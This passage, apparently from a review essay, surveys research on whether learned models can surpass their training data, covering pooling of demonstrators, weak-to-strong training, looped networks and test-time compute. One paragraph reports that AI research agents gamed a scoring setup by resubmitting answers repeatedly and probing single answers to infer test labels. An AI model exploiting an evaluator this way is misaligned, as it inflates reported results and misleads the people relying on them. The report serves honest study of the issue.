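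Meeting this condition does not guarantee transcendence. If the lawyer and the cryptographer from the earlier example each write 60 percent of the answers in their own field, the condition holds, but their imitator averages 74 percent, just below the cryptographer's 75. If each writes 70 percent, it averages 78 and surpasses both. The imitator can surpass both even at a temperature of 1, because the improvement comes from each expert writing most of the answers in their own field rather than from a vote.

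To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and varied how closely the demonstrators kept to the clusters they knew. With enough demonstrators, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each demonstrator knew only 1 percent of the facts. Accuracy improved as demonstrators kept more closely to the clusters they knew. Some online writing may be less selective than anything in this test, where even the least selective demonstrators were five times as likely to write down a fact from a cluster they knew completely as one from a cluster they knew nothing about.

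### Combining facts that no one person knows

Unlike denoising and selection, generalisation can work even when no demonstrator produces the right answer, so it comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether AI can go beyond human knowledge. Abreu and colleagues tested generalisation with questions that require two facts, such as where the founder of a certain company was born. One demonstrator knows who founded the company and another knows where that person was born, but no demonstrator knows both.

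The researchers trained a language model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. To show it how two-step questions work, they added 80,000 two-step facts whose two parts lay within one demonstrator's knowledge. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34 percent of the new two-step questions correctly. Simply guessing the answer of the right type that appears most often with the second relation would have scored about 20 percent.

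Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. The researchers think this happened because training favours simple solutions. A network can easily memorise a few two-step facts, but as the number grows, it becomes simpler to learn a general procedure for looking up the first fact and using the result to look up the second. Writing the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37 percent, while varying the wording of the two-step facts made no difference.

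The largest improvement came from chain of thought, which lets the model write down the intermediate step. When it first names the founder and then gives the founder's birthplace, it gets over 60 percent right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation back into selection, because each fact the model writes is one that some demonstrator knows. The model then only has to learn what each specialist knows and put the facts in order.

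These results are evidence that an imitator can reach conclusions that none of its demonstrators could. But the conclusions were only one step beyond the individual facts, and the model had practised the same kind of step on 80,000 examples. Abreu and colleagues say that their three modes leave out "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that is not a combination of its demonstrators' abilities.

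### Cunningham's five mechanisms

In 2023, Cunningham gave a similar list of five ways an imitator might beat people: noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. The first two correspond to denoising and selection, interpolation is close to generalisation, and the last two are additions. In his formal model, interpolation can give an exact answer to a question that nobody in the data could answer.

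In a small version of the model, the world consists of three unknown numbers, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and every question asks for their sum with given plus or minus signs. Suppose the true values are 5, 2 and 1. Both people have seen that $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 8$. One has also seen that $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 4$ and can work out only $w_2$. The other has seen that $w_1 + w_2 - w_3 = 6$ and can work out only $w_3$. Neither can be sure of $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$. A computer that learns from both people's records can add 4 and 6 and subtract 8 to get the correct answer, 2.

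Cunningham's example of interpolation in real language models is translation between two languages when no single person speaks both. He thought models could do this in principle, but knew of no explicit confirmation when he wrote the essay.

In Cunningham's model, pooling can also make answers worse. Suppose the two people write down their best guesses about every question, including questions they have never seen answered. Cunningham conjectures that the computer would then learn the average of their beliefs. In the example, a person who knows only that two numbers add up to 6 would guess that each is 3. One person's guess for $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$ would therefore be $-2$ and the other's would be $-1$, so the computer would answer $-1.5$, although the correct answer is 2. It would also get some questions wrong that one of the two people could answer perfectly. If the two people had instead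 recorded what they observed, the same evidence would have produced a perfect answer. Cunningham therefore expects language models to do badly on subjects where the people who write most know least, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

The mechanism Cunningham calls priors concerns the assumptions a learner brings to its data. A person and a computer can extend the same data differently, and the computer's way may be better. For example, a model trained on centuries of astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. How someone asks for the prediction would then matter. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, the model might answer as an astronomer would, with the astronomer's errors. If asked to continue a record of observations, it might use the cycle and give a better answer. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten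 people in this way.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their judgements but cannot explain, as when they recognise persuasive writing that they could not have produced. A model that has learned to predict these judgements can search for the text that people would rate highest. This goes beyond imitation in the narrow sense, because the search selects for a high rating rather than for what a person would have written. Cunningham cites a study in which researchers trained a model on human ratings, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. He adds that the comparison may not be fair, because the writers may have had different goals from the raters.

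### Weak-to-strong training

The sources in a pool can also be very different. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model first learns from a large body of text and then learns a particular task from a weaker model's answers. It often outperforms the weaker model at that task. Researchers study this mainly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the weaker model stands in for those people.

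Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which shows roughly the best that it can do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak model and this ceiling that the student covers:

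$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak model scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0.

The students beat their teachers in almost every test, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size but almost nothing when the teacher was very small. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 percent.

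With unlimited data, the student should learn the teacher's mistakes too, and Burns and colleagues note that its PGR would then be zero, as one would expect from Proposition 1. In practice, the student sees a limited number of examples and already has a good grasp of many tasks from its earlier training, so the true answers are easier for it to learn than the teacher's particular errors. When the gap in size was large, students often improved at first and then got worse during training as they began to pick up those errors. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence, even when it disagreed with its teacher, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the smallest teacher and largest student.

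EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic experiment with openly available models and found the same effect on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. Its attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed, and there were at best weak signs that the confidence term helped at this scale. Disagreement between student and teacher is also central in theoretical work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

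More recent results are much higher, at least on small models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for better training methods. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

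One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and then combines its label with the student's initial opinion. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked on mathematics but not on programming. When the researchers tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's opinions properly, so the test may be weak evidence of whether the approach can work at that scale.

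The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by keeping whichever random starting point scored best, and some by changing one answer and watching the score to work out the correct label for that test question. The researchers used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit than the other two, but they still recommend testing the agents' ideas on new data.

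### Beating the labels is not beating all the training data

Weak-to-strong training is limited evidence for upward generalisation. The student clearly surpasses its teacher, but the teacher's weak labels are only a small part of what the student has learned from. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their large models had probably encountered simple science questions like those in one of their tests, along with many people's correct answers. A student that answers such questions better than its weak teacher may still be worse at them than the people who wrote the text it learned from. Even a PGR of 1 means only that the student does as well as it would have done with correct labels.

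Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much the earlier training matters. As students, they used hundreds of versions of two families of language models, saved at different points in the text-prediction stage. The students began to beat their teachers only after enough training on text, and the change was fairly abrupt. In their mathematical model, the student improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's systematic errors. Most of the student's advantage in language tasks therefore seems to come from text that the weak teacher did not write.

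Burns and colleagues did find one case that copied human answers cannot explain. They used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to label pictures for a stronger model that had previously learned only from unlabelled images. The stronger model did much better than AlexNet. It had never seen a person or a better program perform the task, so it could not have been recalling their answers. But it had learned from many images which pictures resemble each other before AlexNet labelled any for it.

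## The view that longer computation reaches harder problems

Pooling can remove mistakes a learner picks up from its sources, but some problems are hard because they take more steps than any problem in the training data. According to the third view, a learner can solve such problems if it has learned a repeatable step in training and then repeats it more times than it did in training.

### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

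An ordinary network with 30 layers does 30 steps of work in sequence on every problem, easy or hard. In many networks for images and strings, each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so information moves one position per layer. This limits how well they can do running parity, the task of marking at each position in a string of 0s and 1s whether the count of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). The last digit of the answer depends on the first digit of the input. If the string is longer than the network is deep, the first digit of the input cannot affect the last digit of the answer, so the network can only guess it.

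Making a network deeper adds parameters, and training on short strings may not give those parameters values that work on long ones. A recurrent network, which repeats one block of layers as the maze networks do, can run for longer without new parameters. Running for longer helps only if the block has learned a step that makes further progress towards the solution when repeated.

Running parity has such a step. Every position holds a current answer, which starts at 0. At each iteration, the position compares its own input digit with the current answer of the position to its left. Its new answer is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The first position has no left neighbour, so it uses 0 instead. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, the answers develop like this:

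| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iteration 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Iteration 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Iteration 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iteration 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Iteration 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Iteration 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After n iterations, the first n digits of the answer are correct, and further iterations don't change them. The rule doesn't depend on the length of the string. A network that learned it from 32-digit strings could solve a 512-digit string in 512 iterations, but after 32 iterations it would have settled only the first 32 digits.

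### From logic problems to mazes

The networks in these experiments have to find a rule from examples. An early success was NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues presented in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). It worked on satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. NeuroSAT had to learn the whole procedure, whereas in Neuro#, a later system by Vaezipoor and colleagues, a hand-written solver carries out the repeated steps and the network only guides it.

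NeuroSAT keeps a list of numbers for each variable, each variable's negation, and each condition in the formula. At every iteration, the variables and conditions that occur together exchange messages and update their numbers. The researchers trained it on random formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 iterations, and the training labels showed only whether each formula had a solution. It still learned to search for solutions, and the researchers could read the solutions it found from its internal numbers. It solved 70 percent of the solvable formulas with 40 variables.

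On solvable formulas with 200 variables, NeuroSAT found a solution for fewer than 10 percent when it ran for 26 iterations and for 25 percent when it ran for four times as long. It also solved 85 percent of formulas that encoded questions about small networks, such as whether three colours are enough to give every pair of linked points different colours. These formulas averaged over two and a half times as many conditions as the 40-variable ones. Conventional solvers were still far more reliable.

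Repetition alone does not produce a general procedure. When the researchers trained the same design on formulas whose contradictions came from a few fixed patterns, it reached 100 percent accuracy on the test set. It seems to have memorised the patterns, and the researchers did not expect it to recognise any others.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested recurrent networks on running parity, mazes and chess puzzles. After training on 32-digit strings, a recurrent network with 48 layers, counting each repetition of its block as new layers, solved 35 percent of 40-digit strings. An ordinary network of the same depth solved 23 percent. When the recurrent networks ran for longer, they solved more than 90 percent of the harder strings. Ordinary networks with up to 528 layers solved at most 53 percent of 40-digit strings and 27 percent of 44-digit strings.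 The recurrent network's answers also settled from the start of the string towards the end, much as in the table above.

For mazes, the researchers trained networks on 9-by-9 grids and tested them on 13-by-13 grids, counting an answer as correct only if it marked the entire path exactly. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70 percent. For chess, they trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on puzzles rated above that, where extra iterations also helped, but only modestly.

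### Why networks get worse when they run for too long

In one of the maze examples, the network's answer was correct for two iterations, and then a few squares flipped. This deterioration is called overthinking. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found that it prevented these networks from solving much larger problems, and they identified two causes.

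The first is that the network receives the problem only at the start. It then has to carry the problem in its internal numbers, where small distortions can build up until the problem is lost. The second is that ordinary training rewards the right answer after a fixed number of iterations, such as 30. The block can learn behaviour that works only at a certain point in the sequence, and training doesn't teach it to keep a correct answer unchanged at iteration 31.

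Bansal and colleagues addressed the first cause by feeding the original problem into the block again at every iteration. They addressed the second by running the network for a random number of iterations, then training it to reach the answer from that point after a further random number. This rewards the block for improving any partial solution, whatever the iteration.

With both changes, networks trained on 32-digit strings solved 97 percent of 512-digit strings after about 200 iterations, while the older design solved none. They need fewer than 512 iterations because the block contains several layers and moves information several positions at a time. Networks trained on nine-by-nine mazes solved 97 percent of 59-by-59 mazes with both changes and 83 percent without the new training, but failed without repeated access to the problem. On 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201, the networks with both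 changes got 74 exactly right and had a single wrong pixel in another 20. In chess, the two changes raised accuracy by about 4 percent.

The paper also reports a preliminary test of networks trained with a different method, which penalised slow solutions. These networks solved 93.8 percent of 33-by-33 mazes but none of the 59-by-59 mazes. Success on somewhat harder problems is therefore weak evidence that a network will solve much harder ones.

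In another test, the researchers let a network work on one maze for 50 iterations and then replaced its internal numbers with those from a different maze. The network still solved the original maze if it received that maze as input at every iteration.

### Path independence

Anil and colleagues argue that this kind of recovery helps explain upward generalisation. They call a network path independent if, for a given problem, it ends up in the same state whatever state it starts from. The rule "add 1, then halve", applied repeatedly, has this property. From 0 it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, from 10 it gives 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125, and both sequences approach 1. The rule "add 1" lacks this property because the result depends on the starting number and on how many times the rule is applied.

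Let $x$ be the problem, $z$ the network's internal state and $f_w$ the block of layers with parameters $w$. Each iteration replaces $z$ with $f_w(x, z)$. A fixed point is a state $z^*$ that the block leaves unchanged:

$$z^* = f_w(x, z^*)$$

The correct answer in the parity table is a fixed point, and the rule reaches it from any starting answers. Anil and colleagues use the term "equilibrium models" for networks that compute their output by looking for a fixed point.

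Path independence requires weight tying, which means using the same parameters at every iteration, and input injection, which means supplying the problem $x$ to the block at every iteration, as Bansal and colleagues did. Without weight tying, the network has a fixed number of layers and cannot run for longer. Without input injection, the problem would enter only through the starting state, so a network that reached the same final state from every starting state would give the same answer to every problem. A network with both features can still fail to learn path independence.

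The Asymptotic Alignment (AA) score measures how path independent a trained network is. For two mazes, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on each maze from its usual starting state, normally all zeros, for many iterations. Call the final states $z_A$ and $z_B$.
2. Run it on maze A again, but start from $z_B$. Run it on maze B again, but start from $z_A$. Call the new final states $z'_A$ and $z'_B$.
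3. Compare the two final states for each maze by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(z_A, z'_A) = \frac{z_A \cdot z'_A}{\|z_A\| \, \|z'_A\|}$$

4. Average the results. In practice, the researchers use many problems and several starting states for each.

On thirteen-by-thirteen mazes, a network with an AA score of 1.00 solved every maze, while one with a score of 0.32 solved 87 percent. On 64-digit parity strings, a network with a score of 0.99 was 100 percent accurate, while one with a score of 0.62 was 67 percent accurate. The researchers also searched for the starting states that most misled these networks. Accuracy fell to zero for the two low-scoring networks but did not change for the high-scoring ones.

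The same pattern appeared across different depths, learning rates and training methods. Networks with higher AA scores were more accurate, as long as they ran for enough iterations at test time. The correlation also held for individual problems. If a network reached the same state from different starting points, its answer was usually correct, so this check can help to identify wrong answers when nobody knows the right ones.

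A correlation could have some other cause, so the researchers retrained 12 parity networks in ways meant to change their path independence. In one version, half of the training examples started from random noise instead of zeros. In another, the number of iterations varied at random. Both changes raised the AA scores and improved accuracy on both short and long strings. A third version, which penalised the network for reaching similar states from different starts, lowered both the AA scores and accuracy.

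Some of the networks trained from random starts were only six layers deep in training and did poorly at that depth. With much more computation at test time, they reached perfect accuracy on 32-digit strings and nearly perfect accuracy on 64-digit strings.

These interventions are fairly good evidence that path independence contributes to upward generalisation, although random starts and random running times could also help in other ways. Path independence does not guarantee a right answer, since a network can settle on the same wrong one every time. Some accurate networks ended in a small repeating cycle of states rather than at a single fixed point. The detailed experiments cover only parity and mazes, but smaller tests on blurred digits, matrix inversion and a task on graphs gave similar results.

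Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied the maze networks independently and were more sceptical about what they had learned. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, they report that the networks are prone to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, if every training maze has only one route, finding any route earns the same reward as finding the shortest one. Training on more varied mazes fixed some of the failures but did not help the networks solve larger mazes. A network can therefore solve much larger mazes than it was trained on and still fail when the mazes differ in another way.

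### Looped transformers

Since 2025, much of this research has moved to transformers that repeat their layers, usually called looped or recurrent-depth transformers. Some experiments still use artificial tasks, where researchers can make the test problems harder by a known amount.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out mathematically why extra loops can first help and then harm. Their task is to decide which points in a network of links are connected, directly or through other points. The model is a simplified transformer that receives the links only at the start. After $t$ loops, its state is

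$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t - 1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right)$$

$P$ is a table of the direct links, and raising it to the power $3^t$ spreads information along paths of up to $3^t$ links. Each loop therefore triples the model's reach. $E$ is a table in which all pairs of points look equally connected. Training determines the number $\gamma$, which controls how much of the real pattern of links is kept.

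Extra loops would do no harm if $\gamma$ were exactly 1, but training makes it slightly less. Information has not spread completely by the end of the training loops, so the model's estimate of the connections is slightly wrong, and shrinking that estimate a little towards $E$ lowers the average error. Suppose a model trained with two loops keeps 90 percent of the pattern after two loops. It keeps 71 percent after three, 35 percent after four and 4 percent after five. Eventually, unconnected points look connected.

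Extra loops therefore help only within a limited range. Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on paths of four points. It solved paths of 16 points perfectly with six loops but failed with fewer or more. Training with more loops brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens this range.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on invented facts and on questions that combine them. The models had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. One test used problems that were new but no harder: two-step questions about facts that had never appeared in a combination during training. A four-layer transformer learned the task when it went through its layers twice. An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely, and so did an eight-layer one that used the same amount of computation as the looped model.

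The researchers' explanation is that an ordinary transformer may store a fact only in its early layers, which the model has already passed when it needs the fact for the second step. A looped model goes through those layers again. The same limitation may also help explain why Abreu and colleagues' model did badly on two-step questions until it could write down the first step.

Kohli and colleagues also tested questions that needed more steps than any in training, such as ten instead of five. Looped models could answer questions with more steps if they ran for more iterations, and models trained with a varying number of iterations did best. Overthinking occurred again on questions that needed very many steps. The number of iterations in training did not depend on the difficulty of the question, which is more realistic than tests where researchers match the two.

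A longer problem can be harder in some respects but not in others. Transformers use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) reports that looping this operation clearly beat a single pass on sequences longer than those in training. The longer sequences were more complex, but they also contained more examples of the rule the model had to continue.

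### Looped language models

Ordinary language models can gain extra steps by writing out their reasoning, because each new token takes another pass through the layers. A looped language model repeats some of its layers before producing each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduces a looped model, Huginn, and reports large gains on reasoning tasks from extra computation at test time. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained on 800 billion tokens and uses up to 50 loops. Its developers also observed path independence, but they describe the model as a proof of concept.

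This is good evidence that a general language model can use extra loops, but much weaker evidence of upward generalisation. Researchers tested Huginn on standard reasoning benchmarks, and no scale exists for comparing the difficulty of those questions with that of the hardest material in its 800 billion tokens of training text. The questions may have been new to the model without being harder than what it had trained on.

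It is also unclear how much of these models' ability comes from looping. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that the headline results for Huginn and Ouro, another looped language model, come from comparisons with ordinary models trained on different data. In a small comparison by Ouro's developers, a deeper ordinary model outperformed the looped one for the same amount of computation. Training can also become unstable. Ouro's developers cut the number of loops from eight to four after sudden jumps in the model's error.

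*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) surveys methods that keep models stable over many loops, or that turn an existing language model into a looped one. One method stops the looping at a random point during training, which improves the model's performance at numbers of loops it has not used before. Random stopping resembles the random running times in Anil and colleagues' experiments. However, a model that works well with an unfamiliar number of loops has not necessarily solved a harder problem.

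### Small recursive puzzle solvers

A different argument for repetition came from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which consists of two small networks that repeat at different rates. It has 27 million parameters in total and was trained on about 1,000 examples. It beat large language models on difficult sudoku puzzles, mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then reported better results with a simpler system, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, more than most large language models of the time.

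As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it, TRM holds the question, a current answer and a working state. It updates the working state several times using all three, then uses the result to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. TRM has weight tying, and it also has input injection because the question is available at every update.

The benefit of HRM's two-level design is doubtful. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that later analyses attribute much of HRM's gain to repetition rather than to the hierarchy. TRM's success with one network fits that conclusion.

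A high score on any of these puzzles does not by itself show upward generalisation, because the test puzzles can be new to the system without being larger or harder than those in its training data. ARC-AGI also has no simple measure of difficulty like the width of a maze. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several recursive solvers with an ordinary non-recursive network. The recursive solvers did much better on sudoku and mazes, but the ordinary network was already competitive on ARC-AGI-1. No system scored above 12 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

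The comparison also included Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a grid of cells. TRM did about as well as the ordinary network, but two other recursive solvers were more accurate and stayed accurate when the test data differed from the training data. Overall, repetition helped most in tests designed to measure generalisation. That supports the third view, but it also makes these systems' ARC-AGI scores weak evidence for it.

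### Are the tasks too simple?

Short, well-known algorithms can compute running parity and find a path through a maze. Harder versions of these problems need more repetitions of a step that the easy versions require. Much of the work people care about may be different. A difficult proof can depend on an idea that no easier proof contains, and repeating familiar steps for longer may never produce it.

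Researchers can also adjust the difficulty of these tasks precisely. *DART* (2026), which develops a new training method for recurrent networks, mentions doing so by making the problem larger or giving less information about it. Researchers can't do this with most real tasks. Even in chess, Schwarzschild and colleagues were unsure whether higher-rated puzzles needed more computation, because the ratings reflect how often people fail to solve them.

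Proponents reply that these simplifications make it possible to isolate the mechanism. Researchers can be sure that a 59-by-59 maze is larger than anything in the training data. They can generate new mazes, so a network cannot rely on memorised answers, and they can change the number of iterations while keeping everything else the same. None of this is possible when a language model trained on much of the internet answers exam questions. The experiments therefore establish that a network can learn a procedure from small problems alone and use it on much larger ones, which someone with a purely restrictive view would not expect.

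We know less about how far this carries over to other tasks, but the results so far suggest the gains shrink when no short, efficient algorithm is known. On parity, networks solved 97 percent of strings 16 times as long as those in training. On satisfiability, where the best known methods can take an extremely long time on some problems, NeuroSAT solved 25 percent of formulas with five times as many variables as those in training. In chess, improvements to the networks added only a few percent. These comparisons are rough, because NeuroSAT is an older design and five times as many variables makes a formula far more than five times as hard to search.

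## How language models use extra attempts and longer reasoning

Most language models can't repeat their layers, but they can write more text before settling on an answer. A model can make many separate attempts at a problem. It can also search, building solutions piece by piece and using a score to decide which ones to continue. Or it can write one long chain of reasoning in which it tries an idea, checks it and revises it. In each case, the extra computation helps most if the model already solves the problem occasionally and there is a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

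### Many attempts and a verifier

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.01, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 300 attempts include a right answer about 95 percent of the time. If $p$ is 0.001, the same chance of success takes about 3,000 attempts.

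Something still has to pick out the right answer from the attempts. A verifier, which is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct, can do this. If the verifier is perfect, only one of the attempts needs to be right. Software that checks formal proofs is close to perfect, but most tasks have nothing as reliable.

Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. If $p$ is 0.01, 300 attempts produce on average 3 right answers and 297 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts about 3 of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are then right, and further attempts don't improve that share. If $p$ is 0.0001, the share is only about 1 percent. A verifier that is adequate for one problem can therefore be nearly useless for a harder one.

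If $p$ is zero, neither more attempts nor a better verifier will help. A model that samples its output gives almost any text some probability, so $p$ is rarely exactly zero, but it can be so small that no practical number of attempts is likely to produce a success.

Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. This is what a model could score with a perfect verifier. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports it for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model got 35.5 percent right with one attempt and 65.2 percent with 32. If it had had a 35.5 percent chance on every problem, 32 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model must therefore have had a good chance on some problems and almost none on many others.

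### Search and revision

*Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) compared several ways of using extra computation on competition mathematics problems. The simplest is best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete answers and a second, trained model picks the one it scores highest. In beam search, the model writes several versions of the next step and continues only from the highest-scoring ones. In revision, the model writes an answer, then tries again with its earlier attempts in view.

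The experiments used PaLM 2, an older Google model that was poor at revising and checking its own work, so Snell had to train one version of it to revise answers and another to score individual steps.

Beam search did best when the budget was small, but with larger budgets it fell below best-of-N. On easy questions, it showed signs of exploiting mistakes in the scoring model. A search that tries enough steps will eventually find wrong ones that score well, just as more attempts produce more wrong answers that an imperfect verifier accepts. On medium-difficulty questions, beam search remained better than best-of-N.

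Revision worked best on easy questions, where the first answer is often nearly right. On harder questions, it worked best to split the computation between revisions and fresh attempts, which can take a different approach. Choosing the method by question difficulty gave better results than best-of-N while using about a quarter of the computation.

The revision model was trained on sequences of up to four revisions, but its average accuracy kept improving after the fourth. This is a small example of a language model benefiting from more steps than its training included.

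### Exchanging training compute for test-time compute

If extra computation at test time makes a model better, a developer can either train a stronger model or let a weaker one work for longer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) made an early measurement of this trade-off using the game Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from three by three to nine by nine. The networks learned entirely by playing against themselves, searching through possible continuations to choose better moves, much as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did.

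In training, each search examined 64 positions. Jones then tested networks for the nine-by-nine board with searches of 1 to 512 positions and found that larger searches could make them much stronger. A network trained with 10 times as much compute could match another's strength with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. For example, if one network needs to search 150 positions to reach a certain rating, a network with 10 times the training compute needs to search only about 10.

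Jones was surprised that training compute and test-time compute were so easy to exchange, since he had expected search to need far less compute than training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might arise. The exchange has limits, because a search cannot examine fewer than one position and each network's gains level off as its search grows. Hex has exact rules for who has won, so it avoids much of the problem of an unreliable verifier.

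Snell measured the same exchange in language models. He compared a PaLM 2 model that used extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once, and gave both the same total compute. The result depends partly on how much text the models will produce after training. By a common rule of thumb, a token costs about three times as much compute in training as in use. If both models train on $X$ tokens and the larger one later writes $Y$ tokens, then for the same total compute the smaller one can write

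$$14 + 39\,\frac{X}{Y}$$

times as many. This is about 400 times as many if $X$ is ten times $Y$, 53 times if they are equal, and 18 times if $Y$ is ten times $X$. Test-time compute is therefore most attractive for a model that will answer relatively few questions.

The smaller model with extra test-time compute did better on easy questions, and often on those of medium difficulty. The larger model usually did better on hard questions and when the models had to produce a lot of text. Extra test-time compute helped very little on the hardest questions. Snell measured difficulty by how well the base model did on a question, so the hardest questions had the lowest $p$, where the formula predicts that extra attempts help least. More training can raise $p$ itself.

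### Reasoning for longer than in training

Since PaLM 2, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models, usually called reasoning models, to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Training sets a maximum length for the chain, and researchers disagree about whether these models keep improving when allowed to exceed it.

Setlur and colleagues found that most openly available reasoning models did not improve much when allowed to reason for longer than they had in training. On the 2025 AIME, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens left their scores almost unchanged, although 32,000 was only about one and a half to two times the length they had trained with.

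Their explanation uses the sampling formula. Suppose one chain of reasoning contains $k$ guesses, and the model checks each guess before making another. If its checks are perfect, it fails only when all $k$ guesses are wrong, so a longer chain helps in the same way as more attempts. If the model can't tell a right guess from a wrong one, extra guesses help little. Longer reasoning should therefore help most where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

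The researchers tested this with Llama 3.2, a small language model, on two tasks. In the Countdown game, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and checking a proposed solution takes only simple arithmetic. Models trained with limits of about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving when they could use 8 to 16 times as many. In the other task, multiplying large numbers, the model rarely checked its work, and 16 times as many tokens improved accuracy by at most 2 percent. After the researchers trained the model on examples that included checks, it benefited from longer reasoning.

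Reinforcement learning can encourage this behaviour by penalising wrong answers. The penalty makes every token of a failed attempt less likely, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes more likely to continue with another check or idea. Training only on correct solutions instead teaches the model to stop where those solutions stop. If the length limit during training is too short, it penalises attempts that would have succeeded with more tokens, but a very long limit makes training unstable.

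Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. The resulting model, e3-1.7B, kept improving up to 32,000 tokens. Its score on the AIME rose from 35.5 to 43.8 percent with one attempt, and from 65.2 to 67.2 percent with 32 attempts. The researchers take the gain at 32 attempts as a sign that the model had found new solutions, not just become more reliable at old ones. But the competition has 30 problems, so a gain of two points is less than one problem.

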